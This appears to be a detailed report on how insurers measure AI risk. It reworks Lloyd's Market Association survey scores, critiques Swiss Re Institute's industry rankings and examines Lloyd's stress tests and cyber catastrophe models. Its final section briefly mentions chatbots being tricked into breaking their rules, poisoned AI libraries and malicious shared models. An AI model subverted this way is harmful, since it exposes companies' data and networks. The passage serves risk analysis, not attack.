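The four published impact scores are calculated correctly. For professional indemnity, 2.82 × 3.8 = 10.716, which rounds to the published 10.72. However, the detailed commentary on professional indemnity gives a viability of 2.73 and an impact of 10.37. Those figures are also consistent (2.73 × 3.8 = 10.374), so the association probably revised the viability score but missed one of the places where it appeared. Professional indemnity ranks first with a rating of "moderate" in either version.

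The magnitude scores are harder to reproduce, because the association called them weighted averages without publishing the weights. The natural guess is that the five bands score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The cyber answers, read as eight people, would be one in the lowest band, three under 15%, two under 50% and two up to 100%. The report does not mention the one in the lowest band, but that is where the eighth person seems to belong. The average is then:

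(1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 5) ÷ 8 = 23 ÷ 8 = 2.875

The published score is 2.87, so the guess looks good. The same key gives mixed results elsewhere:

- **Accident and health:** 35 ÷ 11 = 3.18, against a published 3.15. Rounding each percentage to a whole number first gives exactly 3.15, which probably explains the gap.
- **Professional indemnity:** The association published only the top two bands, with about 11 people at the full limit and one under 80%. A score of 3.8 is possible if the other seven averaged just under 2, meaning that most of them expected losses below 15% of the limit.
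- **Product recall:** Three people at the full limit and two under 50% already contribute 21 points. Even if the sixth answer scored nothing, the average would be 3.5, well above the published 3.15.

The product recall mismatch is too large to come from rounding, and six whole-number scores cannot average 3.15, since 19 ÷ 6 is 3.17. The published score is identical to the one for accident and health, so somebody may have copied it by mistake, although the association might have used a different method. A magnitude of 3.5 would raise the impact score from the published 4.57, which is "minimal" on the association's scale, to 5.08, which is "low". The report uses "minimal" in its table and "low" in its commentary on the same scenario.

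To assign labels, the association rounded viability scores to the nearest whole number, so 2.6 became 3, or "plausible". But it rounded magnitude scores down, so the 3.8 for professional indemnity became 3, or "medium", and the 2.87 for cyber became 2, or "minor". Rounding these to the nearest whole number would have made professional indemnity losses "sizeable" and cyber losses "medium". The association noted that the cyber score was very close to the next label.

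"Minor" is a misleading word for the cyber answers. The bands are much wider at the top than at the bottom, so averaging their scores understates the large losses. Using the midpoint of each band instead (1.25%, 8.75%, 32.5%, 65% and 90%) gives an average of about 34% of the limit for the eight cyber answers, or £3.4 million on a £10 million policy. The same calculation gives about 42% for accident and health and somewhere near 60% for professional indemnity, so the order stays the same.

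### What such small samples can show

Professional indemnity had an impact score of 10.72 and cyber 9.82, but one different answer could have reversed this headline finding. If one of the eight cyber respondents had chosen the full limit instead of "under 15%", cyber's magnitude score would have risen to 3.25 and its impact score to 11.12, putting it first.

The percentages are just as uncertain. If the respondents had been a random sample of underwriters, the 58% in professional indemnity would be compatible with a true figure from about 36% to 77%. The range would be roughly 7% to 59% for the 25% in cyber, and 19% to 81% for the 50% in product recall. These ranges overlap too much to show which group was most worried about full-limit losses. The true uncertainty is larger because the respondents chose to take part and chose their own scenarios, and people tend to answer questions about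 things that already concern them.

The survey is better evidence on points where nearly everyone agreed. All 19 or so professional indemnity respondents thought that clients were already using AI in their work, and about four in five expected that use to grow within a year. Only a very unrepresentative group would give that result by chance. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that claims have since begun to appear in one part of this business, lawyers' professional indemnity. That fits the underwriters' view of how widely professionals were using AI, but doesn't confirm their view of how large the losses would be.

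### Confidence in clients' risk management

Underwriters mostly trusted their clients to control the risk. Across all responses, 45% thought that existing procedures reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, 37% thought that they were adequate to prevent a severe loss, and the other 18% called them inadequate. Accident and health underwriters were the most sceptical of the four groups, with 27% (about three of 11) saying that the procedures for self-driving cars were inadequate. Yet everyone in the group believed that manufacturers tested the cars in realistic conditions.

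The basis for this confidence is unclear, since the same underwriters often couldn't tell whether a client used AI at all. In professional indemnity, a third of respondents (about six people) did not know whether clients tested their AI systems properly, but only 11% (about two people) called clients' risk management inadequate. At least four must therefore have approved of the controls without knowing whether the AI had been properly tested. They may have been relying on what they knew of their clients in general, since a law firm that checks its trainees' work carefully may well check a chatbot's too.

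The association similarly suggests in its commentary that relying on AI may be much like relying on junior staff to prepare tax calculations, legal research or technical drawings, which professional indemnity insurers have long covered. But it cautions that AI may make mistakes on a different scale, and that the point of using it is speed, which a firm loses if people have to check everything. If so, clients have a financial reason to relax the controls that underwriters trusted in 2025.

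The press release says that confidence in risk management "moderated" the cyber scenario's overall impact, but the published method does not use the answers about risk management to calculate the score. It derives viability from the questions about use, and magnitude from the question about loss size. Confidence could have lowered the score only indirectly, if respondents had good controls in mind when they estimated the loss.

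The underwriters showed "only a modest degree of concern" about the scenarios, but boards of managing agents seem to have been more worried. The association, citing a 2025 report from Lloyd's, noted that many boards had recently ranked AI second only to geopolitics among their risks. Boards also have to consider their own companies' use of AI and the whole portfolio, while the survey asked underwriters about one kind of claim at a time.

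### Why a score per claim cannot measure a catastrophe

The association defined its impact score as an impact "per loss". The survey had no questions about how many policies an event would affect or how large their limits were.

An event with a lower magnitude score can cost insurers more in total, as two invented examples show. In the first, a law firm relies on a precedent that an AI system made up, a client loses a case, and the insurer pays the firm's full limit of £5 million, which scores a 5 for magnitude. In the second, an AI system that plans deliveries fails for a day at 40,000 small companies, each with a policy limit of £1 million. Each company claims £50,000, or 5% of its limit, which scores a 2. The second event costs insurers £2 billion, 400 times as much as the first.

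Cyber had the lowest magnitude score of the four, although an outage of this kind could easily spread if many firms used the same system. Bolivar reported Gallagher Re's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries at once. The comparison with junior staff is also weakest here, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same time, which trainees at different firms don't do.

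Even within a single firm, the size of "a claim" can depend on the wording of the policy. Many professional indemnity policies have an aggregation clause, which sets out when related losses count as one claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May about another of the association's reports, explain that a repeated AI error could be one claim or many. For example, a surveyor's AI tool might make the same error in 40 valuations and cost each client £200,000, when the surveyor's policy has a limit of £2 million per claim. If these are 40 separate claims, each uses 10% of the limit, which scores a 2, and the insurer pays £8 million in all (ignoring the part that the surveyor bears). If they are one claim, it uses the whole limit, which scores a 5, but the insurer pays £2 million, a quarter as much.

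The magnitude scale also stops at one policy's full limit, the most a single claim can reach. A catastrophe is bad for insurers because its losses extend beyond a single policy. A viability score of 3.42 can't be converted into an annual probability either.

The association described the ratings as indicative of respondents' opinions and stated that they did not come from actuarial calculations, claims or exposure data. It also noted that it had not asked how AI might prevent losses, an effect that could be considerable. It had asked some questions about exclusions but withheld the answers because they would mean little without an exact event and clause. It suggested that future research use detailed case studies, each with a specified event, policy wording and limit.

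The Lloyd's Market Association deals with accumulation, the build-up of losses across policies, in other work. In March 2025, a month before it launched the survey, it published a report on managing cyber exposures, which discussed how insurers could model accumulation and why the data for doing so were hard to collect and standardise (Lloyd's Market Association, 2026). Its *Finance, Actuarial and Exposure Management Update, Q3 2026* (2026) reports that its working groups on casualty scenarios and on uses of AI were still making progress in October 2026, but does not say whether the casualty scenarios will include AI.

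## Swiss Re's AI risk scores from incidents, past losses and patents

In *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024), the reinsurer Swiss Re's research arm, Swiss Re Institute, tried to rank whole industries by AI risk using data, a year before the Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters to rate single events from their own knowledge. It scored ten industries for 2024–2025 and again for 2032–2034. Information technology had the highest risk score in the earlier period and health care in the later one.

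The researchers used news reports of AI incidents, patents, and one year of American insurance losses. As in the underwriters' survey, the results are scores, not amounts of money.

### How the model works

Swiss Re Institute gives the formula as:

AI risk = F(Probability, Severity)

The function F averages each industry's probability and severity with equal weight, after the researchers put both on a common scale ("normalised" them).

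For present probability, they took 13,398 incidents from the AI Incidents Monitor, in which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects AI incidents reported in the world's media since 2014. They used text-processing software to sort the incidents by industry and by six kinds of risk:

- bias;
- cyber, meaning attacks on AI systems or malicious use of them;
- performance, when a model does its job badly;
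- lack of ethics, accountability and transparency;
- intellectual property, such as training a model on copyrighted books;
- privacy.

One incident can fall under several of these. An industry's share of all the incidents then stands in for its probability of having one.

To estimate future probability, the researchers used 41,742 patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization's database, reasoning that companies will be using today's inventions in eight to ten years. They searched for 22 AI terms together with keywords for each industry, and sorted the results by the risks each invention might bring. The report's summary calls these patent applications, but its appendix says they were patents granted between January 2022 and March 2024.

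Severity depends on five kinds of loss: physical injury, property damage, cyber incidents, reputational damage, and business interruption with other economic losses. Each is weighted by its share of American non-life insurance losses in 2022. The researchers used stand-ins for some of these figures, such as liability losses for reputational damage and, for business interruption, whatever remained after subtracting everything else.

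Swiss Re Institute did not publish the five weights, the normalisation method or the final scores. It gave a figure for only one industry's share of the incidents (55%, for information technology) and did not explain how it turned the text of an incident or a patent into a severity score. It also gave no error rate for the software's sorting or margin of error for the ranks.

### The rankings

| Industry | Overall, 2024–25 | Probability | Severity | Overall, 2032–34 | Probability | Severity |
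|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Energy and utilities | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Health and pharmaceuticals | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other services | 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Mobility and transport | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Finance and insurance | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Government and education | 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Manufacturing | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
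| Media and communications | 9 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Agriculture, food and drink | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Swiss Re Institute groups insurers with banks and ranks them sixth and then seventh. For this group, it mostly discusses biased lending. Health care rises in the ranking because AI could help with many of its tasks, from paperwork to diagnosis, and because mistakes can injure or kill patients.

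Energy ranks second overall in 2024–2025 although it ranks ninth for probability. The likely reason is that IT services account for 55% of the incidents, while the other nine industries average 5% each. On a common scale, those nine are close together near the bottom, so severity decides their order. Without IT services, the current overall ranking matches the severity ranking except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, so the 13,398 incidents had little effect on the order beyond putting IT services first.

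The mix of risks also changes. Ethics, accountability and transparency fall from 38% of the total to 18%, while performance rises from 12% to 29%. Swiss Re Institute expects performance to become the main AI risk once developers have solved the early problems. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in performance risk, since in 2023 it helped Armilla launch a warranty that pays when an AI model underperforms.

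### Following health care through the calculation

The published figures allow a reader to rebuild health care's severity score. The shares below are each risk's part of the industry's total.

| Kind of risk | Share, present | Severity, present | Share, future | Severity, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, accountability, transparency | 39% | 17.9 | 17% | 10.1 |
| Privacy | 21% | 7.7 | 20% | 8.3 |
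| Performance | 15% | 23.1 | 29% | 42.2 |
| Bias | 14% | 11.4 | 21% | 31.5 |
| Cyber | 6% | 6.8 | 11% | 7.2 |
| Intellectual property | 5% | 45.9 | 1% | 28.9 |

Multiplying each present share by its severity and adding up the results gives:

0.39 × 17.9 + 0.21 × 7.7 + 0.15 × 23.1 + 0.14 × 11.4 + 0.06 × 6.8 + 0.05 × 45.9 ≈ 16.4

The published score is 16.3. The same calculation for the future gives 23.3, or 23.5 after adjusting for shares that add up to only 99%, while the published score is 23.6. The method also reproduces both published transport scores (12.4 and 18.6), so it is almost certainly the one the researchers used.

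Health care's severity score thus rises by nearly half, entirely because the table's future severities are higher, mainly for performance and bias. If only the shares of each risk changed, the score would fall slightly, to about 15. Swiss Re Institute does not explain the higher severities. The only loss data it describes are from 2022, so the increase presumably comes from the text of the patents, the least documented part of the model.

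Some of the severity scores are hard to believe. Intellectual property in health care scored 45.9, the highest of all 120 in the study and twice the score for performance failures, which include wrong diagnoses. The institute defined the intellectual property category mostly in terms of training data and AI output, so drug patent disputes, which can be enormously expensive, probably don't explain the score.

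Energy's cyber score rises from 0.2 to 2.8, but by the calculation above, the industry's overall severity falls from about 16.8 to 12.6, in line with its drop from first to fifth place for severity. According to a heading in the report, severity scores for energy could increase tenfold because of cyber incidents, but this is true only of the cyber score.

Health care's share of the patents is not public, so readers cannot combine its severity with its probability. It still ranks first for 2032–2034 on any average of the two measures, because it leads on both. Below it, transport, energy and IT services rank high on different measures, so other weights could easily change their order. IT services would also lose first place in 2024–2025 if severity had enough weight.

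### Problems with the data

Press reports are a biased sample of AI failures. Journalists write about famous companies and strange or outrageous events, while a firm that loses money because its AI misread an invoice will probably keep quiet. This may be why ethics, accountability and transparency account for 38% of present risk, even though much public outrage never leads to a claim. Reporters also tend to name the technology company behind a system, which could inflate the share of IT services when the harm happened in a hospital or a shop. Attention and losses can also change independently. AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's ranking of global business risks between 2025 and 2026, while confirmed AI losses remained limited.

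Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, such as incidents per customer or per mile. Swiss Re had such rates for self-driving cars, from a study with Waymo that Swiss Re Institute cites. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to no injury claims, while human drivers would have caused about four (1.11 per million miles). Property damage claims were 0.78 per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers.

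Yet transport rises to second place in the ranking for the 2030s. This is consistent with Waymo's record, because that record is short and a rare failure across a whole fleet could still be very costly. But the scores include only the harm that AI does, so they would not reflect the benefit if self-driving cars replaced human drivers and halved the number of crashes.

Patents record inventions, many of which companies never use. Companies can also adopt AI without patenting anything, as a hospital does when it subscribes to a chatbot. A patent usually takes more than a year to obtain, so most of those behind the forward-looking half of the model must describe work that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Patents are a particularly poor guide to copyright disputes, because inventors have little reason to mention them. This may be the real reason intellectual property shrinks from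 5% of the risk to 1%.

The loss data come from a year in which AI caused few insured losses, so they can show what injuries and fires cost in general but not which of them AI will cause. The weights are also based on total losses, so they partly measure how common a loss is, which the model is supposed to capture under probability. If insurers paid a million injury claims of $5,000 each and 100 factory claims of $10 million each, the totals would be $5 billion and $1 billion. Injury would get five times the weight of factory damage, although each factory claim is 2,000 times larger.

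It also gives more weight to the kinds of insurance that many people buy. Cyber insurance was still a small market in 2022, with about $13 billion in premiums worldwide, so it would have had a small weight however bad the attacks were. None of the study's 20 cyber severities is above 9.3.

Finally, the scores are relative, because an industry's probability is its share of a total that is always 100%. If IT services had 55 of 100 incidents today and 150 of 1,000 in 2033, their share would fall from 55% to 15% while their incidents nearly tripled. An insurer can use the ranking to decide which industries to study first, but not to set a premium or judge whether AI risk as a whole is growing.

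### Swiss Re's own caveats

Swiss Re Institute warned that its cyber scores might be too low because there had been few attacks on AI systems to learn from and patent data doesn't capture criminals' methods. If criminals came to target AI as they already target other software, the risk could be significantly higher.

The researchers also left out legal and regulatory risk, people's overdependence on AI, and behavioural risk, because they considered these risks unpredictable and less relevant to insurance. The study had no category for AI agents either. A company's risk from letting an agent act unchecked would be closest to overdependence, which the study excludes.

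The warning about cyber soon looked justified. In November 2024 Chatterjee, who co-wrote the study, presented the model to actuaries, along with four examples of claims that AI had already caused. The largest loss in the slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Chatterjee, 2024), was $26 million, after fraudsters imitated a senior manager of the engineering group Arup in a video conference and ordered transfers of money. By comparison, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim that it had rejected older applicants because of their age. Four selected examples prove little, but the most expensive involved malicious use, which belongs to the risk category with the lowest average severity in the model. Chatterjee also relabelled the "current" severity scores as "historic", which is more accurate because they are based on incidents since 2014.

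### The 2025 report on emerging risks

Swiss Re publishes SONAR, a report on new or changing risks, each year. Its ideas come from a company platform of the same name, where underwriters, client managers and other staff share and comment on early signs of trouble. The report's ratings are high, medium or low, so it is closer to Lloyd's written judgement than to the scoring model.

In June 2025, Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2025) rated digital technology, including AI, as high and described it as mostly a matter for liability insurance. It also gave a high rating to deepfakes and disinformation, with effects expected soon, because people can use them to fake insurance claims as well as to rob companies. It rated new health care technology, such as AI diagnosis and robotic surgery, as medium. Health care came first in the 2024 ranking, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since *SONAR* rates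 the effect on insurers and the 2024 ranking compares industries. Swiss Re also thought that AI could reduce health insurance claims by catching illness earlier, a benefit that the 2024 model left out.

The 2025 report used different incident data and got very different results. Swiss Re counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up from 140 in 2023, using the volunteer-run AI Incident Database and a database of AI lawsuits. The OECD monitor had supplied an average of about 1,300 a year. Malicious use made up 51% of the 2024 incidents, up from 16% in 2020, while unfair treatment fell from 50% to 13%. In *Tech-tonic shifts*, the cyber category, which included malicious use, made up only 5% of present risk.

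An underwriter relying on the 2024 figures would have thought malicious use a minor problem, while the 2025 figures would have put it first. AI did not change that much in a year. The two studies define their categories differently, and the earlier one may well have classified many deepfakes under ethics. The chart with the later percentages is also misleading, because its title describes them as shares of "total losses" when the underlying databases record incidents and lawsuits.

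### The publications of 2026

By January 2026 the institute was writing less about which industry would suffer most and more about how AI would affect insurers' whole business. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), a short paper in its sigma insights series, predicts that AI will increase demand for insurance at first, as companies build data centres and power lines that need cover. Gallin's *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand* (2026) reports that investment in data centres could reach $7 trillion by 2030 in some scenarios from the consultancy McKinsey.

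The institute expects that demand will later shift between industries more than it grows. For example, if AI takes over most of the calls at a call-centre company, the company will have fewer buildings and staff to insure. Its premiums will fall, while the owner of the data centre that runs the AI will pay more. Insurers that specialise in the shrinking industries could lose business even if the total market holds steady. In 2024 Swiss Re Institute called AI cover a significant opportunity for insurers and did not warn of this risk to their existing business.

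The largest number in the January paper is an estimate of shareholders' losses. The institute estimated that a sustained 20% fall in the valuation of AI-heavy American shares relative to earnings could wipe out at least $10 trillion of household wealth, Global Reinsurance reported. Insurers would not pay for those losses, although their own investments would probably suffer.

Gallin reports that the institute considered data on past AI losses still very limited and thought forward-looking models might struggle to keep up with the changes. The same criticism applies to the institute's own 2024 model.

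The institute also wrote more directly about accumulation. In 2024 its closing paragraph mentioned that silent AI cover could cause losses to build up unseen. In 2026 it named the growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a cause. Insurance News' *AI boom brings emerging risks for insurers* quotes it as saying that an algorithmic error or cloud outage can lead to claims on cyber, liability and business interruption insurance at the same time, which a ranking that treats each industry separately can't show.

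In March 2026 Swiss Re published another paper, this one about a more traditional kind of accumulation. A single AI data centre can now cost $20 billion, so one hailstorm could damage a great deal of insured property at once.

Swiss Re's cyber team takes a calmer view of AI. Its annual report, *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, argues that AI mainly amplifies existing cyber risks and has not created new categories of insured loss, and says that AI-related cyber claims remain limited (covered in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*, September 2026). Ordinary cyber policies may already cover some AI failures, because an AI model can count as a "computer system" under their wording.

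Swiss Re's cyber team had claims to work with, which were not available for the 2024 scores. Swiss Re found that over the past five years an average of ten cyber losses a year had exceeded $120 million, roughly the average policy limit that large American companies buy. It suggests that some companies may need to double their limits, which would also bring more business to reinsurers. Most of these losses came from ransomware and data breaches, and the figures do not show how many involved AI.

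## Stress tests and catastrophe models that put figures on cyber losses

Swiss Re's scores rank industries but don't estimate how much a bad year could cost. Insurers already have such estimates for cyber attacks and computer outages. Lloyd's requires its syndicates to estimate their losses from set disaster scenarios, and modelling firms sell software that simulates large numbers of cyber events. Most of this work covers cyber risk in general. Since 2024, some modellers have tried to identify which parts of that risk AI changes, and one has published the odds of an unusually bad year.

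### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, estimated that a cyber attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes the hypothetical event as a simultaneous and highly sophisticated attack on several financial organisations.

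The researchers measured the damage in GDP, the value of what an economy produces. According to Lloyd's notes on the method, they started from a forecast of GDP without the attack and estimated how far the attack would push output below it over five years. For example, a country forecast to produce $1 trillion a year might fall 4% short in the first year, then 3%, 2% and 1%, and recover by the fifth. It would lose $40 billion + $30 billion + $20 billion + $10 billion, or $100 billion, which is 2% of its five-year GDP. The notes don't include the shocks that the researchers assumed for each country, so readers can't check this step for the payments attack.

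For events that spread across borders, the researchers add up the countries' losses to get regional and global totals. They did so here, and the regional losses come to $3.44 trillion. The largest are in North America ($1.13 trillion) and Europe ($962 billion).

They modelled the attack at three levels of severity. Lloyd's did not include the loss at the middle level in its announcement, but readers can infer it from the other figures.

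| Severity | Stated probability | Lloyd's label | Global loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | $9–10 trillion (inferred) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

Lloyd's expected loss, $140 billion, is the sum of each level's loss multiplied by its probability. The major and extreme levels contribute about $73 billion and $19 billion, which leaves $48 billion for the severe level. Dividing that by the severe level's 0.5% probability implies a loss of $9.6 trillion, though rounding in the published figures could change this by a trillion or so. Dividing the expected loss by the total probability of 3.94% gives $3.55 trillion, close to the headline figure, so the headline is an average of the three levels weighted by probability. It is nearer the bottom of the range because the mildest attack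 accounts for 84% of the total probability.

Lloyd's says the percentages are chances over the next five years, but the labels beside them fit annual chances. An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has about a 16% chance of happening at least once in five years, far more than 3.32%. The attack costs an average of $28 billion a year if the percentages cover five years, or $140 billion a year if they are annual. Lloyd's also calls the expected loss an "average annual loss" in its glossary, which suggests that the percentages are annual and that Lloyd's described them wrongly in the announcement.

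Insurers would pay very little of the $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's put worldwide cyber premiums in 2022 at just over $9 billion, about a quarter of 1% of the loss. Other kinds of policy might pay too, but the announcement doesn't estimate how much of the loss is insured. Lloyd's, which sells more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance, presents the gap in cover as a reason to expand it.

The payments attack is one of nine scenarios in the series. Lloyd's and CIR Magazine name others, including geopolitical conflict, a pandemic, economic stagnation, and extreme weather that causes food and water shortages. None of these is about AI. Attackers could use AI to break into a payments system, but the loss calculation starts after they have broken in. If AI doubled the chance of an attack at every level of severity, the expected loss would double to $280 billion, but the headline figure of $3.5 trillion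 would not change.

### The Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's says that its work with Cambridge does not replace or inform its mandatory stress tests, the Realistic Disaster Scenarios. In these tests, Lloyd's describes a disaster, each syndicate estimates what it would pay out on its policies, and Lloyd's adds up the estimates to assess the effect on the whole market.

Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* sorts the stress tests into three sets. Every syndicate must report on the compulsory set, which covers windstorms, earthquakes, a British flood, terrorism and cyber risks. A specialist set, which includes aviation collisions, satellites and liability, applies only to syndicates whose losses would exceed a threshold. For the third set, each syndicate designs two scenarios of its own, covering large losses that the other sets miss. None of the sets has a category for AI.

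These tests can limit how much insurance a syndicate sells. Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) caps the loss from a scenario at 80% of the sum of the syndicate's required capital and forecast profit before reinsurance pays, and at 30% after. A syndicate that must hold £100 million of capital and expects a £20 million profit therefore has limits of £96 million before reinsurance and £36 million after. If it estimates a £90 million loss from a cloud outage, it needs reinsurers to take at least £54 million of that, or it must sell less cyber cover. A compulsory AI scenario would require syndicates to make the same calculation for AI losses.

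Lloyd's requires four cyber scenarios. Three of them are a cloud outage, a power or infrastructure outage, and a major malware attack, according to Business Wire. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, designed these three with Lloyd's underwriters and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. The Lloyd's Market Association took part over 15 months.

AI could cause any of these three scenarios. Criminals might use a model to write the malware, or an AI tool might misconfigure a cloud service. A syndicate estimating the cost of a three-day outage can mostly ignore what started it, as long as its policies don't exclude that cause. But all three scenarios involve systems that stop working or come under attack, so they don't cover an AI model that keeps running normally and gives thousands of firms the same wrong answer. The resulting claims might fall on professional indemnity policies.

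The two scenarios that syndicates define for themselves could fill this gap. They must represent the largest accumulations that the set scenarios don't cover, so a syndicate worried about a faulty AI model could choose that. When syndicates submit their plans for 2027, they must for the first time complete a form giving each scenario's name and whether it is a natural catastrophe, so Lloyd's will be able to count how many chose AI. However, the 80% and 30% limits don't apply to these two scenarios for syndicates with their own internal models.

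### The search for new cyber scenarios

Lloyd's began developing four new cyber scenarios with modelling firms and the association in late 2025, according to Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*. It was responding to changes in the risks and to feedback about whether the existing scenarios were still relevant. During 2026 syndicates were to keep reporting on the existing scenarios and estimate losses from the new ones twice as a trial, so that Lloyd's could compare the results.

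In May 2026 Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of market performance, told the market that "one of the scenarios is being replaced", probably by the fourth quarter, Insurance Times reported. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Turk also warned that AI was adding uncertainty, because attackers use it and because it raises new questions about what policies cover. Turk said that even without AI, assumptions about cyber catastrophes were wide open to interpretation because the market had no history of them.

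Lloyd's had still not named a replacement in its July guidance, where it asks for four cyber scenarios in the 2027 plans and lists no change to them. That month the Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q2 2026* (2026) reported that work was under way on a formal process for updating, replacing and retiring disaster scenarios. The association's October update doesn't mention a new cyber scenario. It is unclear why Lloyd's was testing four new scenarios when Turk spoke of replacing one. Perhaps only one was nearly ready. No public document shows whether any of the four being tested involves AI.

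Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, ran its own test in May 2026. The three-week exercise simulated a market crash, a hurricane, an earthquake, a British windstorm and a supply-chain cyber attack that disrupted manufacturers. The regulator called it a "fire drill" and focused more on how firms made decisions than on their models. The association reported that the market was more resilient than expected, although some firms suffered badly. Lloyd's welcomed the results on 24 November in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), describing them in the full title as highlighting the market's resilience.

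However, the exercise followed several profitable years, and syndicates could largely rebuild their capital from existing surpluses. The association's members noted that this might not be possible at another time. The association's accounts of the cyber attack don't mention AI.

### How a cyber catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model combines many possible events, each with an estimated frequency, into a curve that shows how likely losses of each size are. To build one, a modeller needs a list of events, estimates of how many insured firms each event would hit and how much each firm would lose, and the policy terms that determine how much of the loss the insurer pays.

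An invented model of an insurer with 1,000 customers has only three events, at most one of which can happen in a year.

| Event | Chance per year | Firms hit | Insured cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cloud outage | 5% | 400 | £50,000 | £20 million |
| Malware attack | 1% | 100 | £1 million | £100 million |
| Long cloud outage | 0.4% | 400 | £400,000 | £160 million |

The modeller draws the curve by starting with the largest loss and adding up the probabilities in order of decreasing loss. The probability is 0.4% for a loss of £160 million, 1.4% for £100 million or more, and 6.4% for £20 million or more. The 1-in-200-year loss is the largest amount with at least a 0.5% chance of being reached, which here is £100 million. The average loss is £2.64 million a year.

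AI can affect several of the model's inputs. If it helps attackers cause long outages and raises the chance of such an outage from 0.4% to 0.6%, the 1-in-200-year loss jumps to £160 million, while the average rises only to £2.96 million. If AI instead helps malware spread to 150 firms, both the loss from that event and the 1-in-200-year loss rise to £150 million. A real model has far more events, so its curve is smoother and such jumps are smaller. But the rare losses can still change a good deal while the average barely moves, and a few years of ordinary claims would not reveal the change.

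The hardest part is estimating how often cyber catastrophes will happen. Hurricane modellers can use a century of storm records, but cyber modellers have only a handful of near misses and have to guess what people will do next year with tools that may not exist yet.

### The 1-in-200-year loss before AI

In 2023 Guy Carpenter (now Marsh Re, part of the broker Marsh) estimated the cyber insurance industry's 1-in-200-year loss at $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The firm had not yet published any work on how AI might change its models, so the range is a baseline for cyber catastrophes without an allowance for AI.

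The top of the range is more than twice the bottom, so modellers disagreed widely even about familiar risks. Estimates of worldwide cyber premiums in 2022 run from Lloyd's $9 billion to about $13 billion, so the loss equals between 1.2 and 3.7 years of premiums. It is less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion from the payments attack, although that figure is lost GDP, not an insured loss.

Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification*, published in March 2026, has no new 1-in-200-year figure among its findings. Scaling up the old range in line with cyber premiums gives a result that is too wide to be of much use and makes no allowance for AI. Premiums were $9 billion in 2022, and in 2023 Lloyd's cited forecasts that they would reach between $13 billion and $25 billion by 2025. If catastrophe losses grew in proportion, the range would now run from about $23 billion to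 $93 billion. Premiums are also a poor guide to risk when prices are falling, because insurers then take on more risk for each dollar of premium.

Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re's *Triple threat* (2024) presents a malware model for estimating losses across the industry. It is a useful check on the work of Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, which collaborated closely on both the Lloyd's scenarios and the main study of how AI changes the models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

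### Four routes from AI to accumulation

In August 2024 Guy Carpenter published its first explanation of how AI could cause losses on many cyber policies at once. *Artificial Intelligence: A Multi-Pronged Driver of Cyber Aggregation Risk* (Berninger, Teo and Fung, 2024) describes four ways this could happen.

- **Software supply:** Many firms depend on the same outside model or AI software, which can fail or come under attack. In December 2022 attackers compromised PyTorch, a popular library for building AI, and people downloaded the malicious version at least 2,300 times. Researchers have also found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face.
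- **New ways in:** People can trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which may expose data or even give them access to the company's network. A model may also simply be wrong, although its code is secure and works as intended.
- **Data exposure:** Companies gather sensitive data in one place to train models. In 2023 AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data through one wrong setting. A breach at Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, affected nearly 200 of its customers in 2024.
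- **Security work:** Some security products can now cut off networks, isolate computers and reset passwords without a person's approval. They need high-level access to do this, as did the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

The examples support some of these routes better than others. One Snowflake breach affected many firms at once. For the second route, however, the paper cites Air Canada, which paid damages after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and Zillow, which wrote off $304 million of houses it had bought based on an algorithm's output. Each mistake cost one company money. Such a mistake would become an accumulation only if it occurred at many firms, perhaps because they all used the same model.

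The CrowdStrike outage is a better precedent for the fourth route, although nothing suggests that AI played a part in it. The outage showed that a trusted security product can disable its own customers' computers. An AI product with the same access could do this by mistaking harmless activity for an attack and isolating thousands of healthy computers. The paper recommends that people keep the power to stop or reverse such decisions.

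It also argues on economic grounds that AI suppliers tend to become concentrated. A supplier with more customers gets more data, which improves its product and brings in more customers. More of insurers' policies would then depend on each supplier, even if no single firm took a larger risk than before.

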